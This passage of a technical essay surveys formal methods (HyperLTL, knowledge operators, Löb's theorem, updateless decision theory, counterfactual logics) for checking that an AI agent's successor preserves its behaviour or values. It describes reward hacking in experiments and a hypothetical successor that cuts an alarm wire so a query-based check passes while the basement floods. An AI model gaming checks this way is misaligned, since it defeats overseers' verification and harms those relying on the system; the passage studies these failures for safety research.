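They tested it in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs in each. In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of +5 each time the agent steps on it, and an agent that keeps using the cell pushes the box down. In one robot task, an arm gets a bonus of 50 if its tip stays in a small region for 15 steps. The ordinary learners learned these hacks. With the comparison, agents performed about as well as those trained on the true reward in all seven tasks.

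The experiments also provide some evidence that matching behaviour is the wrong standard. A common defence against reward hacking is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it moves away from a trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any size of penalty would rank the best policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking policy. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, no penalty did so in any of the ten runs. In another grid world, where a supervisor is sometimes absent, such a penalty existed in 40% to 100% of the runs, depending mainly on how they added randomness to the policies. They calculated these rankings from finished policies and didn't train agents with the penalty.

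It's less clear how much the comparison itself contributes. In five of the seven tasks, agents did just as well when they skipped it and trained on a reward model frozen after an initial period of safe training. The comparison clearly helped in the task with the absent supervisor, where nine of the ten runs without it did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. But it slows training, by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2 in the robot tasks.

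The method depends on that initial period because the agent learns what the designers intended from examples without hacking. Without any such examples, it did no better than the ordinary learner. If the reward model already gives a hack high reward, the hack will pass the comparison. In most of the experiments, the agent could also run both policies in the true simulator, which is rarely possible outside simulated environments.

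The standard of comparison can also change. The reward model and value function stay frozen only while the agent scores the two copies. Afterwards, they keep learning from the transitions it has accepted, so the agent judges the thousandth update by a different standard than it used for the first. Each 2ε guarantee applies only to the difference between the agent and a copy that skipped one transition, so it doesn't establish how far the agent could drift from the one that started training.

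## The view that the original agent must be able to trust its successor

Designers or a model checker, working from outside the agent, could make any of the comparisons described so far. But an agent that chooses its own successor has to act on what it believes, and it may have no grounds for believing a comparison even if it is true. Suppose the request-and-answer agent can hand over to one of two programs it cannot inspect: successor 1, which answers as the original would, or successor 2, which always answers A. If the original picks blindly and gets successor 1, it has preserved its behaviour by luck.

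So there are three different statements about a successor:

- Its runs compare with the original's in the required way.
- The original knows that they do.
- The original can prove that they do.

HyperLTL can express the comparison. Knowledge and proof need other tools.

### Knowledge as a quantifier over traces

Logics of knowledge extend LTL with an operator K, "the agent knows". An agent can't distinguish two traces at step i if it has observed the same things on both of them up to that step. The definition is then:

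K φ is true at step i of trace t if φ is true at step i of every trace in T that the agent can't distinguish from t at step i.

For the sealed programs, let T contain the runs with either program, and let φ be the claim that every y from now on gets the answer B. Just before a handover to successor 1, φ is true. But to the original, the run so far looks the same as one in which successor 2 takes over and answers a later y with A, so K φ is false. If the original could read the program before the handover, it could tell the two runs apart, and K φ would be true.

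K works like a hidden "for all traces", but HyperLTL and epistemic temporal logic, as mentioned earlier, each express things that the other can't. Finkbeiner credits this finding to Bozzelli and colleagues (2015). To see what HyperLTL lacks, imagine an observer who sees nothing and only counts the rounds. Such an observer knows that there is no y request in round n only if no run has one in that round. F K ¬y therefore means that there is a single round in which no run has a y request. The HyperLTL formula ∀π. F ¬y_π allows a different round for each run, and naming more traces only helps with that many runs at a time. HyperQPTL adds quantifiers over propositions, so it can mark one round for all the runs at once:

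∃q. ∀π. (F q ∧ G(q → ¬y_π))

Conversely, the knowledge operator K links two runs only through what the agent has observed so far, while HyperLTL can compare them in any respect and in every round.

K also attributes too much knowledge to the agent. Behaviour preservation is a statement about the whole system T, so it has the same truth value on every trace. If it is true, the agent "knows" it, whatever it has observed. That's why the example had to put both programs into one system. The agent also "knows" every theorem of mathematics, since theorems are true on every trace. A real agent could read a successor's entire program and still not work out what it will do, and K can't represent this kind of ignorance.

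### Successors too capable to simulate

An agent with the successor's program could try running it on possible requests and comparing the answers with its own. But if the successor needs a million steps to choose an answer, a simulation will usually need at least as many, and the original may not have enough computing power to run it. If it did, it could give the successor's answers itself and would have less reason to build a successor. A less capable agent that can't produce the successor's trace can't compare it with its own. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, consider how an agent's reasoning about its future versions can be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

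The programmers of Deep Blue faced a similar problem when they ran it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, their reasoning about how the program searched through possible games justified an abstract belief that it was "trying to win". In the theory of agents that approve their successors, the corresponding rule is that the original agent may refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action that the successor takes is safe".

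The rule matters more for value preservation than for behaviour preservation. If the successor gives exactly the same answers as the original, the original can predict them by working out its own. Quantified reasoning is also possible when the successor has a simple structure, as in the earlier proof about a round counter and a single bit. Such reasoning is much harder when the successor's safety depends on how the successor itself reasons.

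### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that act only when they have proved that an action is safe. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would approve a successor with the same one, so the design can repeat like tiles on a floor.

Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in the agent's proof system". Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic:

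If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

This means the system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. To prove this, suppose the system proves □φ → φ. A standard method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to □L → φ.

1. If L has a proof, so does □L → φ, because the two are equivalent. The system can also check the proof of L, which gives a proof of □L. Together, these give a proof of φ. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
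2. Combining this with □φ → φ, it proves □L → φ.
3. That is equivalent to L, so it has proved L, and it can therefore prove □L.
4. From □L and □L → φ, it proves φ.

Now suppose that the original wants to approve a successor that also acts only on proofs of safety, in the same proof system. For every action b, it has to show

successor takes b → safe(b)

From the successor's design, it can show

successor takes b → □safe(b)

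To infer that an action b is safe from the fact that it is provably safe, the original agent needs □safe(b) → safe(b). By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. If it could prove this for every action, it could also prove that dangerous actions are safe. So the original agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

The original agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system. To do so, it needs an extra axiom stating that whatever the successor's system proves is true. But the successor lacks that axiom and has to choose a still weaker system for its own successor. An agent that starts with n such axioms can hand over n times.

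Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. One of them adds an unspecified number k to the proof system. If k is positive, the agent may go from a proof of a statement to the statement itself, with k replaced by k − 1. The system can't prove that k is positive, so the agent never gets the unconditional □φ → φ that would cause trouble. Someone outside the system can take k to be as large as they like. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't present this as a realistic way for an agent to think, and it isn't clear what k would mean to the agent.

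This argument leaves "safe" undefined, and hyperlogics can help define it. If "safe" means that the successor preserves behaviour, the HyperLTL formula specifies exactly which runs the original agent has to compare and in what respect. But HyperLTL has no provability operator (the □ in Löb's theorem). Its formulas describe a set of traces and not the agent's reasoning about it, so a more expressive hyperlogic of the same kind wouldn't remove Löb's obstacle.

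The obstacle from Löb's theorem also arises for ordinary trace properties, such as "the successor always answers x with A", so it doesn't depend on the requirement being a hyperproperty. Nor does it arise for every successor. Successor 1 is a lookup table, so the original can prove the comparison by checking two entries. The theorem becomes a problem when the successor will act on proofs that nobody has found yet.

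### Proving that there will be a proof

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) overcomes the obstacle in a small example. A program X receives one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is good if it accepts the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of accepted successors that starts with X.

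The natural design accepts Y if □good(Y). A program of this kind is good exactly when

for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y)

It would have to prove this formula to accept its own copy. By Löb's theorem, the system could prove the formula only if it could also prove good(Y). But if Y refuses chocolate, good(Y) is false, and a sound system can't prove a false statement, so the program rejects its copy.

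Payor replaces "good" with a slightly different notion, written good* here. X is good* if it accepts chocolate and if □good*(Y) holds for every Y that it accepts. The new program accepts Y if □good*(Y). It is good* exactly when

for every Y, □good*(Y) → □good*(Y)

This is trivially true, so the program can prove it and accepts its copy.

The program now has to show only that each future successor will come with a proof, not that all those proofs are correct. People who trust the proof system can go through any chain one program at a time and conclude that every program in it accepts chocolate. The program approves the right successor, but it can't draw that conclusion in general, because it still can't prove that its proof system is reliable.

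Payor calls the method brittle. The new program accepts everything the old one would have accepted, but it rejects a program that accepts Y when given a proof that good*(Y) is provable. This variation seems harmless, and a program that trusted its own proof system would allow it. He also says that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this observation to study agents that maximize expected utility. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version, given some set of possible modifications.

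Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response that it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In a standard example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

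½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

An agent that would refuse after seeing heads has a reason to modify itself beforehand so that it will pay. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it has no such reason. (The predictor's rule is itself a comparison of two executions, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent does on heads.)

Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, as long as utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any such policy, another policy behaves the same without the modification and is therefore just as good. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen every future action doesn't need to trust anyone.

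UDT 1.0, the earlier version, chooses each response separately and is uncertain about the others. This uncertainty means the agent has to consider whether it can trust its successor, but it can also cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent has to press either a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it will probably press red the other time, it presses red. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that plans both presses together.

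The main theorem says that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification:* a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response isn't itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness:* the self-modification is worth as much as an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, combined with giving the fixed response anyway.
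- *Faith in joint argmax:* the agent expects the best combination of a present and a future action to be worth no more than the best present action followed by "whatever future action belongs to the best combination".
- *Action coordination:* the agent is certain that this future action is also the one that looks best when considered separately.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure:* the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

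As an illustration, suppose the request-and-answer agent can rewire itself in the morning so that it will answer the next y with B. By its goal, answering B is worth 5 and answering A is worth 3. The argument goes as follows:

1. By fairness, rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire and later answering B anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of something to do in the morning and an answer to y.
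3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent loses nothing if it picks the best thing to do in the morning and leaves the answer as "whichever belongs to the best combination".
4. By action coordination, that is the answer that will look best when y arrives.
5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent will give that answer in any case. So rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

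Without faith in joint argmax, the argument can fail at step 3. If the agent hasn't worked out which answer is better, it may think A and B equally likely to be better. It then values leaving the choice open at (3 + 5)/2 = 4, even though it knows it will choose the better one. Rewiring to B is worth 5, so it rewires.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Demski and colleagues instead let the agent trust its future choices without knowing what they are, but they acknowledge that their assumptions are still demanding. They compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they say it almost violates the rule against predicting the successor. The agent also needs consistent beliefs about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues describe their results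 as "mathematical sketches".

Like Everitt and colleagues' theorem, this one depends on the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. UDT adds another difficulty because it uses the agent's earliest beliefs. An agent with limited computing power forms those beliefs before it has had time to think, and Demski and colleagues warn that its judgements would be "basically arbitrary". In *coherent care*, Demski argues for UDT but considers its need for a prior, a set of starting beliefs, a real drawback.

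### Learning to trust

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace faith with learning. If the agent may undervalue its future choice by up to ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. The error doesn't grow because the proof uses faith in joint argmax only once. The manuscript treats mistakes about action coordination and the decision procedure in the same way and adds the three errors together.

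The agent then repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns what its options are worth. By fairness, it can learn the value of an irreversible modification without making it. It takes the ordinary action that looks the same, gives the response that the modification would have forced, and sees how well it does. The main result is that the apparent advantage of a self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero.

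An average may not be enough for an agent that can replace itself permanently. Suppose a modification looks better by 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no better in any other round. After 1,024 rounds this has happened 11 times, so the average advantage is about 0.01, and it keeps falling towards zero. Yet there is always a later round in which the agent would rather modify itself, and it only has to do so once to be permanently replaced.

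The manuscript also relies on a new assumption, that the agent's response to one observation doesn't change the probabilities of its responses to another. It offers two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can choose from a restricted set of policies, which might not include the best one, or it can commit to trying every combination of actions again and again, but less and less often. The second method doesn't work for an agent that decides only once, and a permanent handover to a successor may well be a one-time decision.

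The theorems are also still restricted to limited self-modification, and the modified agent must share the original's system of beliefs. If the successor forms its own beliefs, the original has to evaluate decisions based on the successor's estimates, and the manuscript leaves this case open. The theorems therefore apply more directly to an agent that changes one of its own responses than to one that builds a separate program to take over.

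## What "as the original would have" refers to

The request-and-answer agent is a convenient example because its users send the same requests whatever it answers, so the original would have received the same requests as the successor. But most agents affect what they observe next. Once a successor has acted differently, "what the original would have done" can mean several things, and the five views already differ on this before any question of logic arises.

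### Three readings and a leak

In another made-up example, an agent looks after a basement. In each round a sensor reads either "quiet" or "alarm", and the agent waits, pumps or does maintenance. A pipe is leaking, and unless someone repairs it, water reaches the sensor in round 3 and sets off the alarm. In round 4 a storm floods the basement, whether or not anyone has repaired the pipe.

The original waits when the sensor is quiet and pumps when the alarm sounds. The successor takes over before round 1 and immediately repairs the pipe, so the alarm that the original would have answered in round 3 never sounds. After the repair, the successor follows the original's rule.

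We can compare this run with the original in three ways:

- *Query:* show the original the successor's history so far and ask for its next action.
- *Rerun:* go back to the swap point, leave the original in charge and supply the same outside inputs, here the leak and the storm. Whatever depends on the agent's actions may turn out differently.
- *Closest run:* of all the possible runs in which the original stays in charge, take the one most similar to the actual run.

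| Round | Successor | Original, queried | Original, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet, repairs | waits | quiet, waits |
| 2 | quiet, waits | waits | quiet, waits |
| 3 | quiet, waits | waits | alarm, pumps |
| 4 | alarm, pumps | pumps | alarm, pumps |

On the query reading, the two agents differ only in round 1. On the rerun reading, they also differ in round 3. On the closest-run reading, the answer depends on what counts as similar. Suppose the pipe might have been sound. In a run with a sound pipe, the original gets the same four sensor readings as the successor did, and it waits in round 3. If we judge similarity by sensor readings, that run is the closest and the agents agree in round 3, but if we judge it by the pipe and weather, the rerun is the closest and they differ.

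### What each view assumes

| View | What it compares the successor with |
|---|---|
| A single execution is enough | The queried original when checking actions, and a rerun with the recorded demand in the shop example |
| Two executions must be compared | Runs of the original that have had the same inputs so far |
| A combined system | The queried original if its copy receives the successor's inputs, or a rerun if each copy has its own simulated surroundings |
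| Results matter | The original's options after the same history, or the results of a rerun |
| The original must trust its successor | The future that the original expects if it stays in charge from the swap point |

For the request-and-answer agent, these all come to the same thing. None of the five views uses the closest run.

### How the query and the rerun can mislead

Researchers on online learning have studied the difference between a query and a rerun. In their setting, a player chooses an action in each round and an opponent determines the loss. *Regret* measures how much better the player would have done with some other fixed action, y. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁, …, xₜ. The usual definition compares this with

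fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

which keeps the player's actual history and changes only the latest action, like a query. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. Their *policy regret* uses fₜ(y, …, y) instead, so the opponent's reactions change as well, as in a rerun.

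The two measures can be as far apart as possible. In Arora and colleagues' example, a player who opens with one bad action loses 1 point in every later round whatever they do, while a player who avoids it loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, the player who opens badly loses 999 points, but their usual regret is zero because no other action would have helped in any single round.

A successor could exploit the query reading in the same way. Suppose a second successor cuts the alarm wire in round 1. From then on the sensor is always quiet, and the successor waits, as the queried original would. The query shows one difference, in round 1, as it did for the successor that repaired the pipe, but this basement floods in round 3 and stays flooded.

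A rerun can also mislead. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to discourage agents from disrupting their surroundings, which is to subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when the world differs from a baseline. One possible baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. In one of the paper's simulated grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

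If designers penalized a successor for every difference from the original's rerun, the successor would have a similar reason to let the basement flood. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this problem by restarting the baseline at each step from the agent's previous state, which resembles a query. A vase that the agent puts on the belt is still intact one step later, so to capture delayed effects they continue both branches with the agent inactive and compare what happens.

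The two papers seem to disagree because they compare different things. A rerun of the original is a much better guide to how well things would have gone than to what the successor should do in each round, since a good successor may have made the original's actions unnecessary.

### Where the formula stops constraining the successor

The HyperLTL formula for behaviour preservation requires the two versions to act alike only until their inputs differ. If the designers allow maintenance in quiet rounds, through a per-round exception like the earlier one for authorized corrections, the repair in round 1 is acceptable. In round 3 the original's run has an alarm and the successor's doesn't, so the formula no longer compares them. The successor could ignore the storm in round 4 and every later storm, and the formula would still be true.

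Another pair of runs might catch the failure, but only if the original has a run with the readings quiet, quiet, quiet, alarm. If the pipe leaks in every run of the model, no such run exists, because the original never repairs the leak and always gets an alarm in round 3. If the model also includes sound pipes, the run exists and the successor has to answer the storm. So whether the formula constrains a successor in a leaky basement depends on whether the designers also modelled a sound pipe. They could require every successor run to match the readings of some run of the original, but in the leaky model this would reject any successor that repairs the leak.

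There is always a run of the original to compare with the successor's if the formula allows no exceptions, the original and its environment are deterministic apart from the outside inputs, and the formula compares everything through which an agent affects its environment. This follows by induction, because as long as the successor copies the original's actions, each next input is the one the original would have received. The successor can receive inputs that the original never receives only through a permitted difference or through an effect that the formula leaves out, such as its power consumption.

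*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) deliberately leaves the same gap in its definition of a "robustly clean" program. The paper is about software that secretly serves its manufacturer's interests, such as the Volkswagen programs that controlled emissions properly only under test conditions. A program is robustly clean if its outputs stay close to those for a standard input sequence for as long as its inputs stay close to that sequence. Once the inputs have strayed too far, the definition no longer restricts the outputs, even if the inputs come close again. This lets a program stop when an unusual input might make it harmful to continue. But a car's driver decides how far to press the accelerator, whereas a successor that repairs a pipe or cuts a wire changes its own later inputs.

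### Possible repairs

One repair is to excuse a difference in actions only in rounds where the inputs differ. D'Argenio and colleagues generalize this with a function f that limits how much outputs may differ for a given difference in inputs. In their simplified emissions example, official tests cover throttle values up to 1. An honest program always emits half the throttle value. A cheating program does the same within the tested range, but above it emits half the square of the throttle value. Suppose f lets emissions differ by at most half as much as the throttle values. Emissions at throttle values of 1 and 1.5 may then differ by at most 0.25. The honest program passes because it emits 0.5 and 0.75, while the cheating program fails because it emits 0.5 and 1.125. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) applies such a limit at every step.

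In the basement, this would require the successor to pump in round 4, when the alarm sounds in both runs. But it doesn't account for what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose the original's rule is to pump at the first alarm and call a plumber at the second. The alarm in round 4 is the second in the original's rerun but the first in the successor's run, so they act differently although they follow the same rule. Two runs of the original could fail this test for the same reason.

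Another repair is to excuse differences only when the outside inputs differ. The comparison then applies as long as the pipe and the weather are the same, but the successor fails in round 3 because it doesn't pump, and it could pass by pumping a dry basement.

Or the designers can keep the rerun and compare its results with the successor's. Suppose the goal is to keep the basement dry, and we count the rounds that end with water on the floor. The original always pumps the water out in time. If the designers permit both the repair and the cutting of the wire as maintenance, the four tests give these results:

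| Test | Successor that repairs the pipe | Successor that cuts the wire |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLTL formula, with a leak in every run | passes | passes |
| Query, after round 1 | no difference | no difference |
| Actions in a rerun, after round 1 | differ in round 3 | differ in rounds 3 and 4 |
| Rounds that end with water, compared with a rerun | 0 against 0 | 2 against 0 |

Only the last test accepts the repair and rejects the cut wire. But it measures value preservation, so it will not satisfy designers who want behaviour preserved for its own sake.

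A variant judges a single action by continuing both branches. It puts the original in charge after the successor acts and compares the results with those of having the original in charge from one step earlier. With the wire cut, the original would get no alarm and the basement would flood, so the test catches the problem in round 1. After the repair, the original would do at least as well as before. The theorem about realistic agents also uses the future score an action leads to when judging an action taken after the successor's actual history.

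For any rerun, the designers have to decide what counts as an outside input. Storms can safely count as one, since no agent can affect them. People are harder to classify. If an operator visits the basement whenever the alarm sounds, the visits have to be worked out again in the rerun.

When nobody has a model of such reactions, it may be possible to learn them by putting the original back in charge for a while. Arora and colleagues show that this depends on how far back the opponent's memory goes. If the opponent reacts only to the last m actions, a player can repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and treat the batch as one round. A method whose ordinary regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, then has policy regret that grows like T^(2/3), so the average regret per round still falls to zero. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no method can guarantee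 this, because one early action may determine the outcome of every later round. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same idea for opponents who react to the player's last m policies. Once the player has used one policy for m episodes, their reaction depends only on that policy. For a successor, this means that a later trial of the original is informative only if the reactions of the users and the environment eventually stop depending on what the successor did, which doesn't happen in the case of the basement with the cut wire.

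### What makes one run closer than another

The closest-run reading comes from the philosopher David Lewis. On his theory, "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" holds if ψ is true in the closest possible worlds in which φ is true. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, use traces as the worlds. They choose a set X of basic statements and record where each trace differs from the actual trace t. A trace t₁ is at least as close to t as t₂ is if every change in t₁ is also a change in t₂:

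in every round and for every p in X, if t and t₁ differ on p, then t and t₂ differ on p

Some traces are not comparable under this definition. In the basement example, the two candidates are the original's run with the leaking pipe and its run with an intact pipe, with the same storm in both.

| Statements in X | Closest run with the original in charge | Original's action in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
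| Sensor readings | sound pipe | waits |
| Condition of the pipe at the start, and the weather | leaking pipe | pumps |
| Everything in the state | both, and neither is closer than the other | waits in one, pumps in the other |

In the last row, the run with the leaking pipe has an alarm that the actual run lacks, and the run with the sound pipe starts in a different condition. Neither set of changes contains the other. Lewis assumed that one can always say which of two worlds is closer, and Finkbeiner and Siber show that his definition gives odd results without this assumption. The definition requires only that there be some run with φ such that ψ holds there and in every run with φ that is at least as close. It is then true that the original would have pumped in round 3, because we can pick the run with the leaking pipe, and also true that it would have waited, because we can pick the run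 with the sound pipe. Finkbeiner and Siber add an operator called "Universal Would", which requires ψ along every line of ever closer runs and makes both statements false.

Sometimes there is no closest run. Suppose the successor stays in charge forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had eventually handed control back to the original for good. A run with the handover in round 100 is closer to the actual run than one with the handover in round 10, one with the handover in round 1,000 is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis's definition still applies, because it requires only that ψ be true in every run after some point in the series.

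### A logic of counterfactuals, time and knowledge

The 2023 logic doesn't allow one counterfactual inside another or inside a temporal operator. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) remove both restrictions in a logic called YLTL and add an operator K for what an agent knows. They use YLTL to define when people can explain what a system did. In their example, an applicant gets a job offer if her attributes match the recruiter's preference. She could always have got the offer by applying differently, but unless she can see the preference afterwards, she doesn't know which application would have succeeded.

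We can apply the logic to successors, which Finkbeiner and Siber do not do. Write φ > ψ for "if φ were true, ψ would be true", in the sense of Universal Would. If the agent's only actions are to wait, pump and repair, then behaviour preservation becomes

G( (wait → (orig > wait)) ∧ (pump → (orig > pump)) ∧ (repair → (orig > repair)) )

The formula means that whatever the acting agent does in any round, the original would have done the same. It doesn't mention a second trace because the operator > already ranges over the other traces. To require that those who operate the basement know this, we put K in front of each counterfactual.

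The similarity relation is now part of the system's description, and each agent may have its own. It relates three traces, because one trace can be closer than another only relative to a third. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore call the relation itself a hyperproperty. They specify it with a temporal formula and evaluate that formula on a single trace that combines the three, much as self-composition combines two.

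To check a formula, they translate it into a first-order logic, FO[<,E], in which a variable x stands for one round of one trace. The logic can state that a basic statement is true at x, that x comes before y on the same trace (x < y), and that x and y are the same round of possibly different traces (E(x, y)). The translation works as follows:

- "Eventually φ" at x means that φ is true at x or at some later y on the same trace.
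- K φ at x means that φ is true at every y with E(x, y) whose trace has looked the same to the agent up to that round.
- φ > ψ at x also quantifies over points y with E(x, y), and uses the translated similarity formula to restrict it to closer and closer traces.

Every YLTL formula has an equivalent in FO[<,E], which is less expressive than HyperQPTL, and an algorithm already exists for checking finite systems against HyperQPTL formulas. Model checking for YLTL is therefore decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given finite system satisfies any given formula. Finkbeiner and Siber believe this is the first such result for a logic that allows counterfactual and temporal operators to be combined freely. The similarity formula must not contain counterfactuals, because they could make the translation circular.

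The algorithm may be too slow to use. With the current translation, its running time can grow as a tower of exponentials that gets taller as the formula nests more counterfactuals and knowledge operators. Finkbeiner and Siber point out that formulas with only knowledge and time operators are already this hard, and that all their requirements need little nesting. They had not yet built a practical tool.

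A more basic limitation for our purposes is that the logic takes the similarity relation as given. The relation has to meet some formal conditions, such as that no run is closer to the actual run than the actual run itself, but every choice of X in the basement table meets them. The algorithm will correctly report either that the original would have waited in round 3 or that it would have pumped, depending on which relation the designers supply.

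Philosophers have raised a similar objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Lewis's kind of analysis mainly described the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use it to determine which particular counterfactuals are true have been intensely criticized. The entry describes causal models as one of the more explicit alternatives. In such a model, an equation might state that the alarm sounds if there is a storm or if an unrepaired leak has been running for two rounds. We then change which agent is in charge, keep the outside conditions the same and recalculate everything else. In the basement example, this gives the rerun. This makes the choice plainer, because someone has to write the equations and decide which conditions count as outside, but it doesn't remove the choice.

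It matters who makes that choice. In Finkbeiner and Siber's variant of the hiring example, the applicant and the recruiter observe the same things but have different similarity relations, because the applicant ignores possibilities in which her gender is different. The recruiter then knows explanations that the applicant does not. Similarly, an operator who holds the weather and the pipe fixed could know that the original would have pumped in round 3, while a successor that holds the sensor readings fixed could know that the original would have waited.

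## Faster successors, new vocabularies and long chains of successors

The comparisons so far match rounds by number, such as round 5 of one run with round 5 of another, and assume that both agents choose from the same list of actions. A much-improved successor may think faster than the original or do things the original couldn't. It may also come after many replacements, each only slightly different from the one before. Most of the theory for such cases comes from work on compilers and computer security, so the examples about agents are again applications of it.

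### A successor that answers sooner

Suppose the request-and-answer agent now needs time to think. Each request stays on display until the agent has answered it, and the answer appears next to it. The original needs two steps to answer and the successor needs one, but both answer x with A and y with B. With a dash for "no answer yet", these are their runs on the requests x, y (the last state repeats forever):

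| Step | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, – | x, – |
| 2 | x, – | x, A |
| 3 | x, A | y, – |
| 4 | y, – | y, B |
| 5 | y, – | y, B |
| 6 | y, B | y, B |

The HyperLTL formula for behaviour preservation fails at step 2, where both requests are still x but only the successor has answered. So the formula rules out a successor that differs only in speed.

Baumeister, Coenen and colleagues (2021), in *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties*, attribute the problem to the rule that HyperLTL's temporal operators move all traces forward together. In their example, a compiler splits one assignment into two steps, which put a value in a register and then copy it to a public variable. On runs that include this assignment, the variable changes one step later than on other runs. An observer who sees only the variable and has no clock can't tell these runs apart, yet they violate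 the HyperLTL formula for secrecy. Leaving out the operator X stops an LTL formula from detecting repeated states, but a HyperLTL formula can still detect them because one trace may repeat a state while the other moves on.

Their logic, asynchronous HyperLTL, lets one trace stay in place while another advances. A *trajectory* is an infinite sequence of non-empty sets of trace names. At each point, the traces named in the current set move forward one step and the others stay where they are. After the trace quantifiers, a formula has either E ("for some trajectory") or A ("for every trajectory", again unrelated to the answer A).

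In the example, let π be the original's run and π′ the successor's. A suitable trajectory begins

{π}, {π, π′}, {π, π′}, {π}, {π, π′}

This pairs step 1 of the original with step 1 of the successor, then 2 with 1, 3 with 2, 4 with 3, 5 with 3 and 6 with 4. The request and the answer agree in every pair. We can therefore require every successor run to have a match, apart from timing:

∀π′. ∃π. E. succ_π′ → (orig_π ∧ G((x_π ↔ x_π′) ∧ (A_π ↔ A_π′) ∧ (B_π ↔ B_π′)))

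Putting E in front of the formula with W instead would be a mistake. That formula allows different answers once the requests differ, and a trajectory can make them differ by moving one run on to its next request while the other waits. A successor that answers y with A would then pass, because the trajectory could make the requests differ before the formula compared any answers to y.

The trajectory must also be *fair*, meaning that every trace moves forward infinitely often. Without fairness, a successor that never answered y could pass, because the trajectory could hold the original's trace forever just before its own answer.

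Baumeister and colleagues designed the logic to account for the order of actions but ignore how long they take, so a successor that takes a year over each answer also passes. If speed matters, designers can add a deadline, such as "every answer comes within three steps", which is an ordinary trace property. The extra flexibility also makes model checking undecidable for the full logic.

### A successor with different actions

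A compiler translates a program from a source language into a target language, which may have different actions. In the simplest definition, a compiler is correct if every trace of the compiled program is also a trace of the source program. This is the inclusion S ⊆ O again, and it makes sense only if both languages describe events in the same way.

Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, replace equality with a relation s ~ t, which specifies the source traces s that count as matches for a target trace t. A compiler is correct relative to ~ if the following holds for every source program:

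Whenever the compiled program can produce t, the source program can produce some s with s ~ t.

They show that two well-known verified compilers fit this definition with different relations. CompCert compiles C, whose standard leaves the effect of some errors undefined. Once the source program reaches such an error, the compiled program may do anything. CakeML allows the compiled program to run out of memory, which can't happen in its source language. If it does, the two traces have to match only up to that point.

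For a successor, someone has to choose the relation. Suppose the original shop agent can only order stock, but the successor can also borrow items from another shop. No run of the original contains "borrow", so the designers must decide what to match it with:

| "Borrow" matches | Effect on the successor |
|---|---|
| nothing, so we delete it before comparing | It can borrow as much as it likes. |
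| an order of the same size | It can borrow whenever the original would have ordered, although it has to return the items. |
| no run of the original | It fails if it ever borrows. |
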